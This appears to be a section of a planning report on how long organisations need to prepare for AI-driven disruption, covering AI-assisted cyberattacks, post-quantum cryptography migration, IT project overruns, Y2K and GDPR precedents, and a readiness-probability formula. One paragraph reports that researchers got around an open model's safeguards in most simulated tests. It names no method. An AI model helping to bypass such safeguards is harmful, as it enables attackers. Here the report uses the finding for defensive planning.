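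Businesses in Japan reported 1,256 cases of unauthorised access to personal information in the whole of the previous financial year, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 3.4 a day in the previous year, 10 in September and 52 in October. The counts don't separate cases by cause.

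An organisation that needs a year to improve its defences cannot keep up with a fivefold rise in a month. But the figures count reports, which can arrive some time after the attack, and they exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but does not give a share. Other causes, such as a campaign by one criminal group, could explain part of the rise.

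On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had begun rising in September. A manager who waited for official confirmation before acting would have lost more than two months, or about half the buffer.

Official dates need as much scrutiny as survey dates. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's November news release *Cyber chief*. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both statements can be right if the NCSC means more serious attacks, since criminals can target a power company without cutting off anyone's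 electricity. Even then, the serious attacks could come sooner than two years, so a power company shouldn't count on having that long to prepare.

The most useful finding for a small organisation is that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. None of the weaknesses were new. AI agents found them faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could be found in minutes. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

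The parking office can therefore improve its security without an AI defence system by closing old accounts, requiring a second proof of identity at login, installing security fixes sooner and checking that it can restore its data from backups. Some of this takes an afternoon, but finding every forgotten account in a large council could take months. The NCSC's finding also covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

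### A head start for some defenders

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Restricted release gives defenders time to search for flaws with a tool that most attackers lack.

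In June, the security newsletter Risky Business argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That is a fair objection to restricting the model permanently. By late September, Anthropic's own researchers had written that models with similar abilities had arrived. The researchers could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a rival product, but Ament and colleagues, who do not, met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3.

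A few months were nonetheless enough to find thousands of flaws, and each one that a software maker fixed before August left one fewer for the new model's users to exploit. How much this helped depends on how many fixes reached the software's users in time, because the maker has to write and release each fix and the users then have to install it.

The parking office took no part in the programme, but it still benefits if the makers of its software did and if it installs their updates promptly. It benefits little if the maker of its case-handling software no longer issues fixes, or if that software was written for the office alone, since nobody else has a reason to check it. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed systems. Defenders without access get the capability when the open model is released, on the same day as criminals.

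NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that even defenders with access to AI can't use it in the same way as attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker targeting the parking office loses almost nothing if his agent fails a thousand times, but a defensive agent stops the office's work if it wrongly shuts down the payment system even once.

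### The switch to quantum-resistant cryptography

Replacing the cryptography that protects the internet takes far longer than installing a fix, so it needs a much earlier start. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set 2035 as the goal for removing as much of the risk from quantum computers as is feasible. The American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. Its November 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, proposed discouraging the most common versions of the old public-key methods after 2030 and forbidding the old methods altogether after 2035.

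Earlier changes of this kind were slow. According to NIST's draft, a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use, which would mean 2034 to 2044 for the 2024 standards. SHA-1, a method of making the short digital fingerprints used in electronic signatures, is a useful precedent because mathematicians undermined it, not a new machine. Researchers published a serious weakness in 2005. The main web browsers stopped accepting website certificates based on SHA-1 twelve years later, in 2017. In 2022, NIST told federal agencies to stop using it entirely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the weakness was published.

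In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

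The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

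Until now, most planners estimated when the old cryptography would fail by forecasting when someone would build a large quantum computer. They now also have to consider that an AI system might find a way to break it with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would be hard to build in secret and harder to copy, but a mathematical method can leak, or someone else can rediscover it. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third developer may well do the same.

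The open-weight lag gives a rough estimate of when others could repeat the discovery. If the unreleased models had become public on the day of the announcement, and open models took six to seven months to match them, anyone with enough computing power might be able to repeat it in June or July 2027. That is close to the companies' deadline, perhaps by coincidence. The models are still private, so the wait should be longer, and lags measured on hacking tests may not apply to cryptography research. A theoretical weakness can also take years to become a practical attack, as happened with SHA-1, for which researchers first publicly demonstrated one in 2017.

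Mosca's inequality compares the number of years data must stay secret (*x*) plus the years needed to switch to new encryption (*y*) with the years until the current encryption can be broken (*z*). Suppose the housing association from the last section sends tenants' medical details over the internet and must keep them secret for ten years. The table measures time from the end of 2026. Its last column covers the case where someone has been copying the association's encrypted files all along and can read them from the end of 2031.

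| Switch complete | *y* | *x* + *y* | Old code must hold until | Years of files exposed if it falls at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027, the companies' target | 0.5 | 10.5 | Mid-2037 | 5.5 |
| End of 2030 | 4 | 14 | End of 2040 | 9 |
| End of 2035, the US schedule | 9 | 19 | End of 2045 | 14 |

If *z* is five years, the association is late on every schedule, including the companies' own. Even an instant switch would not protect the medical details it sent in 2025. But finishing in mid-2027 would cut the exposed files from 14 years' worth to 5.5.

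The term *x* does not apply to electronic signatures, which show, for example, that a software update really comes from its maker. A criminal who can forge signatures in 2032 gains nothing from having copied old ones, so the association only has to replace its signatures before the code is broken. If *z* is five years, a switch by the end of 2030 would be one year early for signatures but nine years late for medical files.

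Few organisations can copy the companies' timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already planned a switch before they brought it forward, so their full preparation time is longer than the seven months to the end of June. They also write much of their own software. The housing association depends on the suppliers of its tenant database, email and door-entry system, and cannot finish before the slowest of them. It can shorten *y* by asking each supplier now for a date. Until the switch is complete, it can expose less data by sending fewer medical details over the internet.

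## Estimating how long preparation takes

The housing association needs a switching date from each supplier, but the dates it gets will probably be too early. People tend to expect their own projects to go faster than similar ones have, even when they know how late those were. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

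### Reference-class forecasting

Planners can correct for this with reference-class forecasting, which estimates a project's duration from how long similar projects actually took. The organisation divides the actual duration of each similar project by its planned duration, then multiplies its own planned duration by one of these ratios. Using the median ratio gives a completion date that the organisation has roughly an even chance of meeting. A higher ratio gives a later date that it is more likely to meet.

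Suppose the parking office's council has bought five computer systems in the past ten years, and they took 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 times as long as planned. The office has planned eleven months for its new case-handling system. At the median ratio of 1.4, the system would take about fifteen months and be working in mid-June 2028 instead of on 1 February. If the managers wanted to allow for overruns as large as those in four of the five projects, they would use 1.7 and plan for almost nineteen months.

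The hard part is deciding which projects are similar. The council may have bought only one parking system before, which is too few to compare, but a list of all its projects would include unrelated work such as bridges and playgrounds. The projects it chooses should include any it abandoned, because leaving them out makes its record look better than it was. The housing association can apply the same method to its suppliers by asking each one what delivery date it promised for its last major update and when the update arrived.

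### Overruns in IT projects

Five projects are too few to show how bad the worst cases can be. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares cost with the estimate for 4,677 of them. The median project cost about what its planners had estimated. But the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate, because 495 projects, about 11%, cost more than twice as much as planned. The most extreme was a job to adapt a workflow, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

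The typical budget in this sample was therefore realistic, and most of the risk came from a minority of projects that went badly wrong. The true record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and firms that keep good records may also run better projects. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects.

Schedules have the same kind of "fat tail", in which extreme cases are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 projects. For those that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned, their fitted curve implies

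share that took more than *r* times as long as planned = (*r* ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

| Actual duration | Share of these late projects |
|---|---|
| More than 1.5 times the plan | 47% |
| More than twice the plan | 24% |
| More than three times the plan | 10% |

If the office's new system is one of these late projects, it has about an even chance of taking more than sixteen months instead of the planned eleven, and about a one in four chance of taking more than twenty-two. Estimates of the average delay vary among older studies with smaller samples. Three that the researchers reviewed found average delays of 22% or 23%, while a study of 106 software projects at a single company found that they took twice as long as planned.

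The researchers suspect that extreme overruns come from connections between the parts of a system. They simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no dependencies, and one was linked to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component went over budget and the overrun spread along the links. The total costs had a fat tail, as real project costs do. Connections could therefore produce the pattern, though other causes might too. The parking office could reduce the risk by getting the new system to work on its own before connecting it to the council's payment system and the national register of drivers.

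### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer systems stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Everyone knew when these systems would start to fail, but the American government was slow to respond, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the country's audit office, the GAO. In May 1997, only 21% of the mission-critical systems at the 24 largest departments and agencies could handle the new dates. By December 1999, thirty-one months later, 99.9% could.

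Most of the failures that followed were minor. The Defense Department lost the use of one satellite intelligence system and had it fully working again by 3 January. Contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not updated their own systems. An organisation that finishes preparing on time can still have problems if its partners do not.

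The estimated cost of meeting the Year 2000 deadline rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), and the health department's estimate rose twelvefold. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. Agencies also postponed other IT work, including computer security, which delayed their preparation for other threats.

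The government saved time in several ways. In late 1997, the White House budget office made the deadline for installing repaired systems eight months earlier, March 1999, to leave room for delays. Agencies could rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay and offer programmers up to 25% extra to stay. Software that partly automated the repairs made technicians more productive, which eased fears that there would be too few of them. Many companies had said nothing about their readiness for fear of lawsuits, until a law of October 1998 gave them some legal protection when they shared this information. GAO notes that organisations that started late could then learn from what others had published.

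Leadership also came late. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. Its head says in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he may have been the only person willing to take the job.

### Data protection and remote work

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also had a fixed deadline, and most organisations missed it. CMSWire reported that negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2015 and that the rules applied from 25 May 2018. The law allowed two years between its entry into force and that date.

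Shortly before the GDPR deadline of 25 May 2018, 52% of companies in a survey sponsored by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery expected to comply on time, and another 40% expected to comply later. A month after the deadline, 20% of companies believed they were compliant, 53% were still working on it and 27% had not started, according to TrustArc's *20% of Companies Report Being GDPR Compliant Post May 25 Deadline* (2018). In IAPP-EY's 2018 survey of privacy professionals, 56% said their organisations did not yet comply. Almost 20% thought full compliance was impossible, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR*.

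These surveys covered different companies, so the fall from 52% to 20% does not show how many companies missed their own target. Respondents also judged their own compliance, and cautious lawyers may hesitate to call their company fully compliant. Still, the highest figure, 44%, means two years was too short for most respondents.

The shift to remote work in 2020 was much faster. McKinsey's *How COVID-19 has pushed companies over the technology tipping point* reports a July 2020 survey in which executives said how long various changes had taken and how long they would have expected them to take before the pandemic.

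| Change | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| More remote working | 454 days | 10.5 days |
| Moving systems to the cloud | 547 days | 23 days |
| Spending more on data security | 449 days | 24 days |
| Building spare capacity into supply chains | 537 days | 30 days |

The expected durations are weak evidence, because executives estimated them after the event and may have exaggerated how slow their companies used to be. The survey also asked about durations only for changes that companies had made, and many of the solutions were temporary. Changing how the whole business worked took longer. The share of customer contacts that took place digitally rose quickly, from 36% in December 2019 to 58% in July 2020, but much of the business had still not moved online.

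| Preparation | Start | Deadline | Finished on time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs, US government | 21% ready in May 1997 | 1 January 2000 | 99.9% of mission-critical systems | $8.7 billion, as estimated in May 1999 |
| GDPR | Text agreed in December 2015 | 25 May 2018 | 20% to 44% of organisations | No official total |
| Remote working | Early 2020 | At once | Average of 10.5 days, nearly all within a few months | No amount reported |

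### What made some preparations fast

A fixed deadline helps, but GDPR shows it is not enough. While a computer that misreads the date fails on the day, even if nobody inspects it, a company that breaks data protection law may not hear from a regulator for years. It can therefore miss the deadline and keep operating.

The year 2000 work also had a narrower scope than GDPR compliance. Agencies had to make their systems handle dates correctly, starting with the most important systems, and they could test whether the fixes worked. GDPR involved almost every team in an organisation and covered old records in everything from databases to filing cabinets, and there was no simple way to test whether the work was finished. Companies that had their staff work from home in 2020 needed only a workable solution, which they could improve later.

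Approvals probably made up much of the 454 days executives had expected the shift to remote work to take. When McKinsey asked why companies had not made such changes earlier, just over half of respondents said the changes had not been a top priority. Only 14% said disagreement among leaders was an obstacle during the crisis. Much of the expected time may therefore have been start delay, when nobody was working on the change. An organisation that records start delay separately from working time will find out whether it needs to speed up its decisions or the work itself.

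Companies also moved quickly because they already had much of what they needed. Many office workers had laptops and video-calling accounts before the pandemic. Changes to supply chains took longer because companies had existing contracts with suppliers.

Few AI-driven disruptions come with a fixed date. An organisation can set its own deadline, as the White House budget office did when it gave federal agencies until March 1999 to finish their Year 2000 computer repairs, but it can also move that deadline when other work gets in the way. A deadline works better if someone outside the team checks progress. A congressional subcommittee regularly graded the agencies on their repairs, and the Department of Energy said these report cards got the attention of its senior managers.

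### Buying, hiring and changing rules

Rules set a minimum time for some steps in preparation. Under EU law, public bodies must normally give bidders for a large contract at least 35 days to respond to an open tender, or 30 if they can bid electronically. After choosing a winner, the buyer must wait at least ten more days so that losing bidders can object. Choosing the winner usually takes longer than either of these periods. The European Court of Auditors (2023), in *Public procurement in the EU*, found that the average time from the deadline for bids to the award rose from about 62 days in 2011 to 96 in 2021.

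With electronic bids, this adds up to about 136 days, or four and a half months, not counting the time to write the specification. The parking office has allowed four months for buying, which is probably too short if it is in the EU and its contract is large enough for these rules to apply.

The US federal government takes about three months to hire someone. Its target is 80 days from the manager's request to the new employee's first day, but the average in recent years has been around 100 days. Training comes after that, and a post that needs new funding also has to wait for the agency's slow budget cycle.

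Laws take years to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed GDPR in January 2012, more than six years before it applied. It proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text designed around specific uses of AI.

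AI systems change a great deal in three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew within a year from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. At that pace, the tasks would become at least 27 times as long in three years. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, they would become more than 300 times as long.

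Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act. They can partly solve this by putting the aim in the law and letting a regulator update the technical details, though the regulator then needs staff who can keep up with the technology.

Curricula and professional standards also take years to change. England began its latest review of the school curriculum in July 2024, and the government planned for schools to start teaching the new version in September 2028. The International Organization for Standardization says a new standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A nursing college that needs to teach students about AI next year therefore can't wait for a new national standard. It could add a short course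 that existing rules allow and replace it when the standard arrives.

### A formula for AI projects

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, proposes a formula for how long a company has to wait for the benefits of adopting AI:

months to half of full value = 18 ÷ (change capacity^0.40 × data readiness^0.60)

Change capacity covers agreement among leaders, workplace culture and the organisation's record with earlier changes. Data readiness covers how complete, accurate and accessible its records are. Both scores run from 0.50 to 1.00, so the answer ranges from 18 months for an organisation with perfect scores to 36 months for one with the lowest. An organisation that scores 0.55 for change capacity and 0.60 for data readiness would need

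18 ÷ (0.55^0.40 × 0.60^0.60) = 18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 31 months

Data readiness has the larger exponent, so improving it saves more time. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 would save about five months, while raising change capacity from 0.55 to 0.75 would save less than four. Barr gives the American bank JPMorgan Chase scores of 0.92 and 0.94, which gives an estimated preparation time of 19 months. Zions, a regional bank that operates under eleven brands, gets 0.55 and 0.48, for an estimate of more than 35 months, although 0.48 is below the formula's minimum.

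The formula estimates when a company will receive half of the financial value it can eventually expect from AI, not how long the company needs to prepare. A fraud check, for example, has to work fully before the first serious attack, and one that delivers only half of its eventual value by then may be of little use.

The evidence for the formula is also thin. Barr rated ten companies using documents from 2021 and found that those with higher overall AI scores generally improved their profit margins more by 2023. But Barr both designed the scoring system and gave the scores, and unrelated events distorted the results for three of the companies. The test compared scores with changes in profit margins, so it does not show whether the formula's 18-month figure or its exponents are right.

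The starting value of 18 months is particularly doubtful because the paper's own code uses a different one, which rises with the amount of AI the company already uses. A company with an overall score of 4 out of 10 would start from about 35 months and, with the same values of 0.55 and 0.60, would need five years instead of 31 months. The formula is more useful as a reminder to check data and willingness to change before promising a date than as a method for calculating the date.

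### How far AI shortens preparation

The IT projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data all ended by 2014, and AI has since made some software work much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team one to two years. By that estimate, AI made the work roughly three to seven times faster.

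Claude has also written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, as Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. This comparison overstates the improvement, because some of Claude's proofs cover much narrower properties, such as the absence of memory errors for inputs up to a certain size.

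Conditions were unusually favourable in all these cases. The old program showed what the new one had to do, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the AI could find and correct its own mistakes. Bun's developers and GitHub also controlled the software they were rewriting. Most preparations include steps that depend on other people:

preparation time with AI = steps that AI cannot speed up + (other steps ÷ speed-up)

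Suppose AI can speed up the work in four of the parking office's eleven months: two spent on the specification and comparing bids, and two on testing. The other seven are spent on budget approval, waiting for bids and objections, hiring and training. If AI does that four months' work ten times faster, the total falls to 7.4 months. The system would be ready about a month and a half before the appeals exceed what the staff can handle, instead of two months after. Doing the work a hundred times faster would save only another eleven days.

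The 7.4-month estimate is also subject to the planning fallacy. If the project overruns by the council's median ratio of 1.4, it will take more than ten months, and the office will be late again. Nobody yet has a large record of projects that used AI agents, so planners cannot tell whether these projects overrun by less. AI could reduce programming delays without changing those caused by suppliers and approvals.

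AI may help more by letting an organisation skip a step. With an AI agent, one engineer might build a simple case-handling system in a few weeks, so the office would not need to spend four months buying one. The office would then have to maintain the system itself, and the council would still have to check its security and its handling of personal data. Building in-house makes sense for a small tool that the office could replace within a day, but less so for one that takes payments.

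Some steps take a fixed time because their purpose is to give people time. A British employer that plans to make 100 or more people redundant at one workplace has to start consulting at least 45 days before the first dismissal. An AI system could write the consultation paper in a minute, but the staff would still have 45 days. AI could also lengthen some consultations, if people use it to send more and longer responses and officials have to read them all.

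Trust also takes time to build. A housing association that wants to test AI decisions on heating and damp complaints has to run the trial through a winter, when most of these complaints arrive. It can save time by testing the system on old cases first, but tenants may reasonably want to see how the system treats them before they accept its decisions. A mathematical proof that the software never crashes does not show that a refusal to repair a boiler was fair.

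### Typical durations

An organisation with no records of its own can start with the figures below and replace them as it gains experience. The figures exclude the start delay. Each figure for tenders, hiring or rules covers only that step, so a measure that needs several steps in sequence takes as long as those steps combined.

| Kind of measure | Typical duration | Based on | What AI can speed up |
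|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on tools the organisation already has | 2 to 4 weeks in an emergency | McKinsey | Little, because permission is the slow part |
| Rewriting software the organisation controls | 2 weeks to 4 months | Bun, GitHub | Most of the work |
| Filling a post | About 3 months | US government target and average | Sorting applications |
| Buying through a large public tender | 5 to 6 months, including the specification | EU rules and average award times | Writing the specification, comparing bids |
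| Introducing a new IT system | The planned time, or about 1.5 times that if it runs late | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Programming and testing |
| Repairing all important systems by a fixed date | 2.5 to 3 years | GAO | Finding and fixing faults |
| Complying with a broad new law | More than 2 years for most organisations | TrustArc, IAPP-EY | Searching old records |
| Reorganising around AI | 1.5 to 3 years to half the value, possibly 5 | Barr, weakly tested | Cleaning up data |
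| Agreeing on a new technical standard | About 3 years | International Organization for Standardization | Drafting |
| Changing a national school curriculum | About 4 years | England's current review | Drafting, teaching materials |
| Passing and enforcing a major law | 5 to 6 years | AI Act, GDPR | Drafting |
| Replacing a cryptographic standard everywhere | 10 to 20 years in the past | NIST | Finding and replacing old code |

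## Calculating the chance of being ready in time

If the parking office started work on its case-handling system today, the project should take eleven months, and appeals are expected to exceed the office's capacity in twelve. That leaves one month to spare. But the project could easily take sixteen months, and appeals could exceed capacity earlier or later than expected. The managers therefore need to know how likely the system is to be ready in time.

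Cryptographers face the same problem with Mosca's inequality, which gives a yes-or-no answer based on a single estimated date (Shaw, 2026, *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*). *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, calculates probabilities instead. It takes the proposed American deadline of 2035 for ending the use of the old public-key methods and allows three years for the switch. Using forecasts of when a large quantum computer will exist, it estimates an 18% chance that data needing five years of secrecy will be exposed, and an 83% chance for data needing thirty.

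### The formula

An organisation can calculate its own chance from four numbers:

chance of being ready in time = Φ(ln(*L* ÷ *P*) ÷ √(*s*² + *t*²))

*L* is the median lead time, so the disruption is equally likely to arrive before or after it. *P* is the median time from today until the measure works, which is the start delay plus the preparation time. The spreads *s* and *t* measure how uncertain these two times are. The natural logarithm, ln(*x*), is the power to which *e* (about 2.718) must be raised to give *x*. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(2) is 98% and Φ(−1) is 16%. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.DIST(x, TRUE) gives Φ(*x*).

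The formula assumes that both times are log-normally distributed, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a time is always positive, and it is as likely to be under half its median as over double it.

Few managers can name a spread, but many can give a range. If they think there is a 10% chance that a time will be shorter than *low* and a 10% chance that it will be longer than *high*, then

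spread = ln(*high* ÷ *low*) ÷ 2.56

A measure is ready in time if the lead time is longer than the time to get ready, so the logarithm of the first divided by the second must be above zero. This logarithm follows a bell curve centred on ln(*L* ÷ *P*). Its spread is √(*s*² + *t*²), which is less than *s* + *t* because independent errors sometimes cancel out. Dividing the centre by the spread shows how far ahead the organisation is compared with the uncertainty. Engineers similarly estimate the chance that a part is stronger than the load on it, which they call stress-strength reliability, as *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) explains.

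Some evidence supports the log-normal assumption for preparation times. In *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) found that it fitted the durations of project activities in field data from several sources. The assumption also suits projects made up of a few sequential steps. In *Research Notes for Appendix A*, Baker and Trietsch (2010) report that a log-normal curve has less than half the average error of an ordinary bell curve for the sum of three durations of a common skewed type. Nobody has a comparable record of lead times for AI disruption, so assuming that they are log-normal is mainly a convenience.

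### An invented benefit agency

Suppose a state agency that pays unemployment benefit expects AI to cause a surge in claims, both from people who lose their jobs and from criminals who use AI to write false applications. Claims can rise very fast. In spring 2020, new American claims peaked at more than six million a week, according to GAO's *DOL Needs to Further Help States Overcome IT Modernization Challenges* (2023). Fraud is already a constant problem. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) surveyed 34 state agencies, which described organised networks that use stolen identities and automated tools to file claims in several states at once, and some also mentioned the use of AI.

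The agency combines a capability forecast with an adoption lag and estimates a median lead time of 36 months, with *s* = 0.9. This gives a 10–90% range of about 11 months to nine and a half years. The agency is considering an emergency staffing plan (median completion time 3 months), a new identity check (9 months) and a new claims system (36 months). It uses *t* = 0.5 for each measure, so each will probably take between about half and twice its median time.

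For the identity check, *L* ÷ *P* is 36 ÷ 9 = 4, and ln 4 is 1.39. The combined spread is √(0.81 + 0.25) = 1.03. Dividing 1.39 by 1.03 gives 1.35, and Φ(1.35) is 91%. The table shows all three measures, first with the agency's own estimates and then with one change at a time.

| Measure | Start today | Start in a year | Start today, but median lead time is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency staffing plan | 99% | 80% | 96% |
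| New identity check | 91% | 70% | 75% |
| New claims system | 50% | 39% | 25% |

When the two medians are equal, as they are for the claims system, the chance is 50% whatever the spreads.

Even 50% may be too hopeful. GAO examined eight states, and the two that had finished had each taken about six years. That is longer than 68 months, the top of the agency's 10–90% range. With a median of 72 months, the chance of being ready in time falls to 25%. Some timelines are shorter. A state department in Kansas asked for bids in early 2021 and finished its modernisation in less than three years, according to StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026). Smith and Reilly-Hughes told Vermont legislators in *Unemployment Insurance Modernization Project Update* (2025) that the state planned to replace its unemployment system in about two years or less.

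### The effect of a start delay

A year's delay raises the median completion times to 15, 21 and 48 months. The wait for the staffing plan becomes five times as long, while the wait for the claims system grows by only a third. The delay therefore lowers the chance of having the staffing plan ready in time by more than if the surge were likely to come in half the time, whereas an earlier surge would be worse for the claims system.

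The figures for a year's delay are approximate, because they keep *t* at 0.5 even though a wait of exactly twelve months adds no uncertainty. A fuller calculation gives 83%, 71% and 38%, so the approximation is good enough for planning.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) found a similar pattern when it modelled how the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum could switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. A switch that began in 2026 would finish around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer arrived, even if one came as early as 2035. The switch came too late only if the quantum computer arrived early and the start was delayed until about 2033. The technical work took about the same time whenever it began, so the outcome depended on how soon the people who run these networks could agree to start.

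### Where the calculation misleads

The spreads are judgements, and 0.9 may be too small. The AI Futures Project reports that one of its forecasters had a model that gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Counting from August 2026, a log-normal curve through the model's two points has a spread of about 1.2, and a curve through his has about 1.5. These are old forecasts of a capability date and leave out the adoption lag, but a spread of 1.5 would lower the identity check's chance of being ready in time from 91% to 81%. The staffing plan would still have a 94% chance.

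A single assumption can matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one setting in an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of the task horizon is easier than the last.

The log-normal curve also underestimates how often extreme overruns happen. With *t* = 0.5 and a plan equal to the median, about 3% of late projects would take more than three times as long as planned, compared with 10% in the record of IT projects in the last section. Estimating a project's spread from its separate steps can make the problem worse. If four equally long steps can each vary by 50%, the whole project varies by only 25% when the steps are independent, but by 50% when they all run late together. Trietsch and colleagues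 found that activity times within projects are usually correlated.

#### When the two times are linked

The formula treats lead time and preparation time as independent, but fast progress in AI could shorten both. For example, Delaware's labour department planned to use a Google AI tool to review more than 6,500 pending unemployment claims faster while hiring 25 seasonal workers, according to the Cape Gazette's *Delaware Department of Labor launches strategy update*. A better tool might do the same job with less preparation.

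A crisis can have the opposite effect, because an early surge would send many agencies to the same suppliers at once. All eight states in GAO's study relied on contractors to check identities and develop their systems. In April 2021, average waits exceeded four hours at 14 of the 21 state unemployment services that used the identity-checking company ID.me, according to company data reported by CyberScoop.

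To allow for a link, the organisation can replace √(*s*² + *t*²) with

√(*s*² + *t*² − 2*cst*)

where *c* is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times, from −1 to 1. A positive value means that a short lead time tends to go with short preparation, and a negative one means that it tends to go with long preparation. With a correlation of 0.5, the identity check's chance rises from 91% to 96%, and with −0.5 it falls to 87%. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI disruption, so an agency should try both signs.

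Measures also share a lead time, so we can't multiply their separate chances of being ready to get the chance that all of them will be. Evermore and Parker report that staff have to review suspicious claims by hand, which makes review a bottleneck, so the agency's identity check may need the staffing plan to be useful. After a year's delay, multiplying 80% by 70% gives a 56% chance that both will be ready. The true figure is closer to 70%, because a surge that comes late enough for the identity check to be ready usually comes late enough for the staffing plan too.

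#### Unfinished and abandoned projects

The formula assumes that every project eventually finishes, but some are abandoned. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota tried to build a shared unemployment system, but their contractor could not deliver one that satisfied them, and the group broke up. Only Wyoming was left when it introduced its own system in 2019. If the invented agency thinks its new claims system has a 20% chance of being abandoned, its chance of being ready in time falls from 50% to 40% (50% × 0.8).

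Funders can also withdraw money partway through a project. In May 2025 the US labour department ended without notice $29 million of grants for modernising Wisconsin's unemployment systems, according to Wisconsin DWD (2026), the state agency that was using the grants. An agency whose plan depends on one grant should include a scenario without it in its estimate.

The formula treats a measure as either ready or not, but a half-finished measure may have some value. If the agency has hired half of its emergency staff when the surge comes, those staff can still process claims. Half a claims system may be useless, or the finished half may not be the one the agency needs. Ohio, for example, finished modernising its unemployment tax system in 2021 but was still planning the part that handles benefits and appeals in early 2023, and the tax system would do little to help an agency with too many claims.

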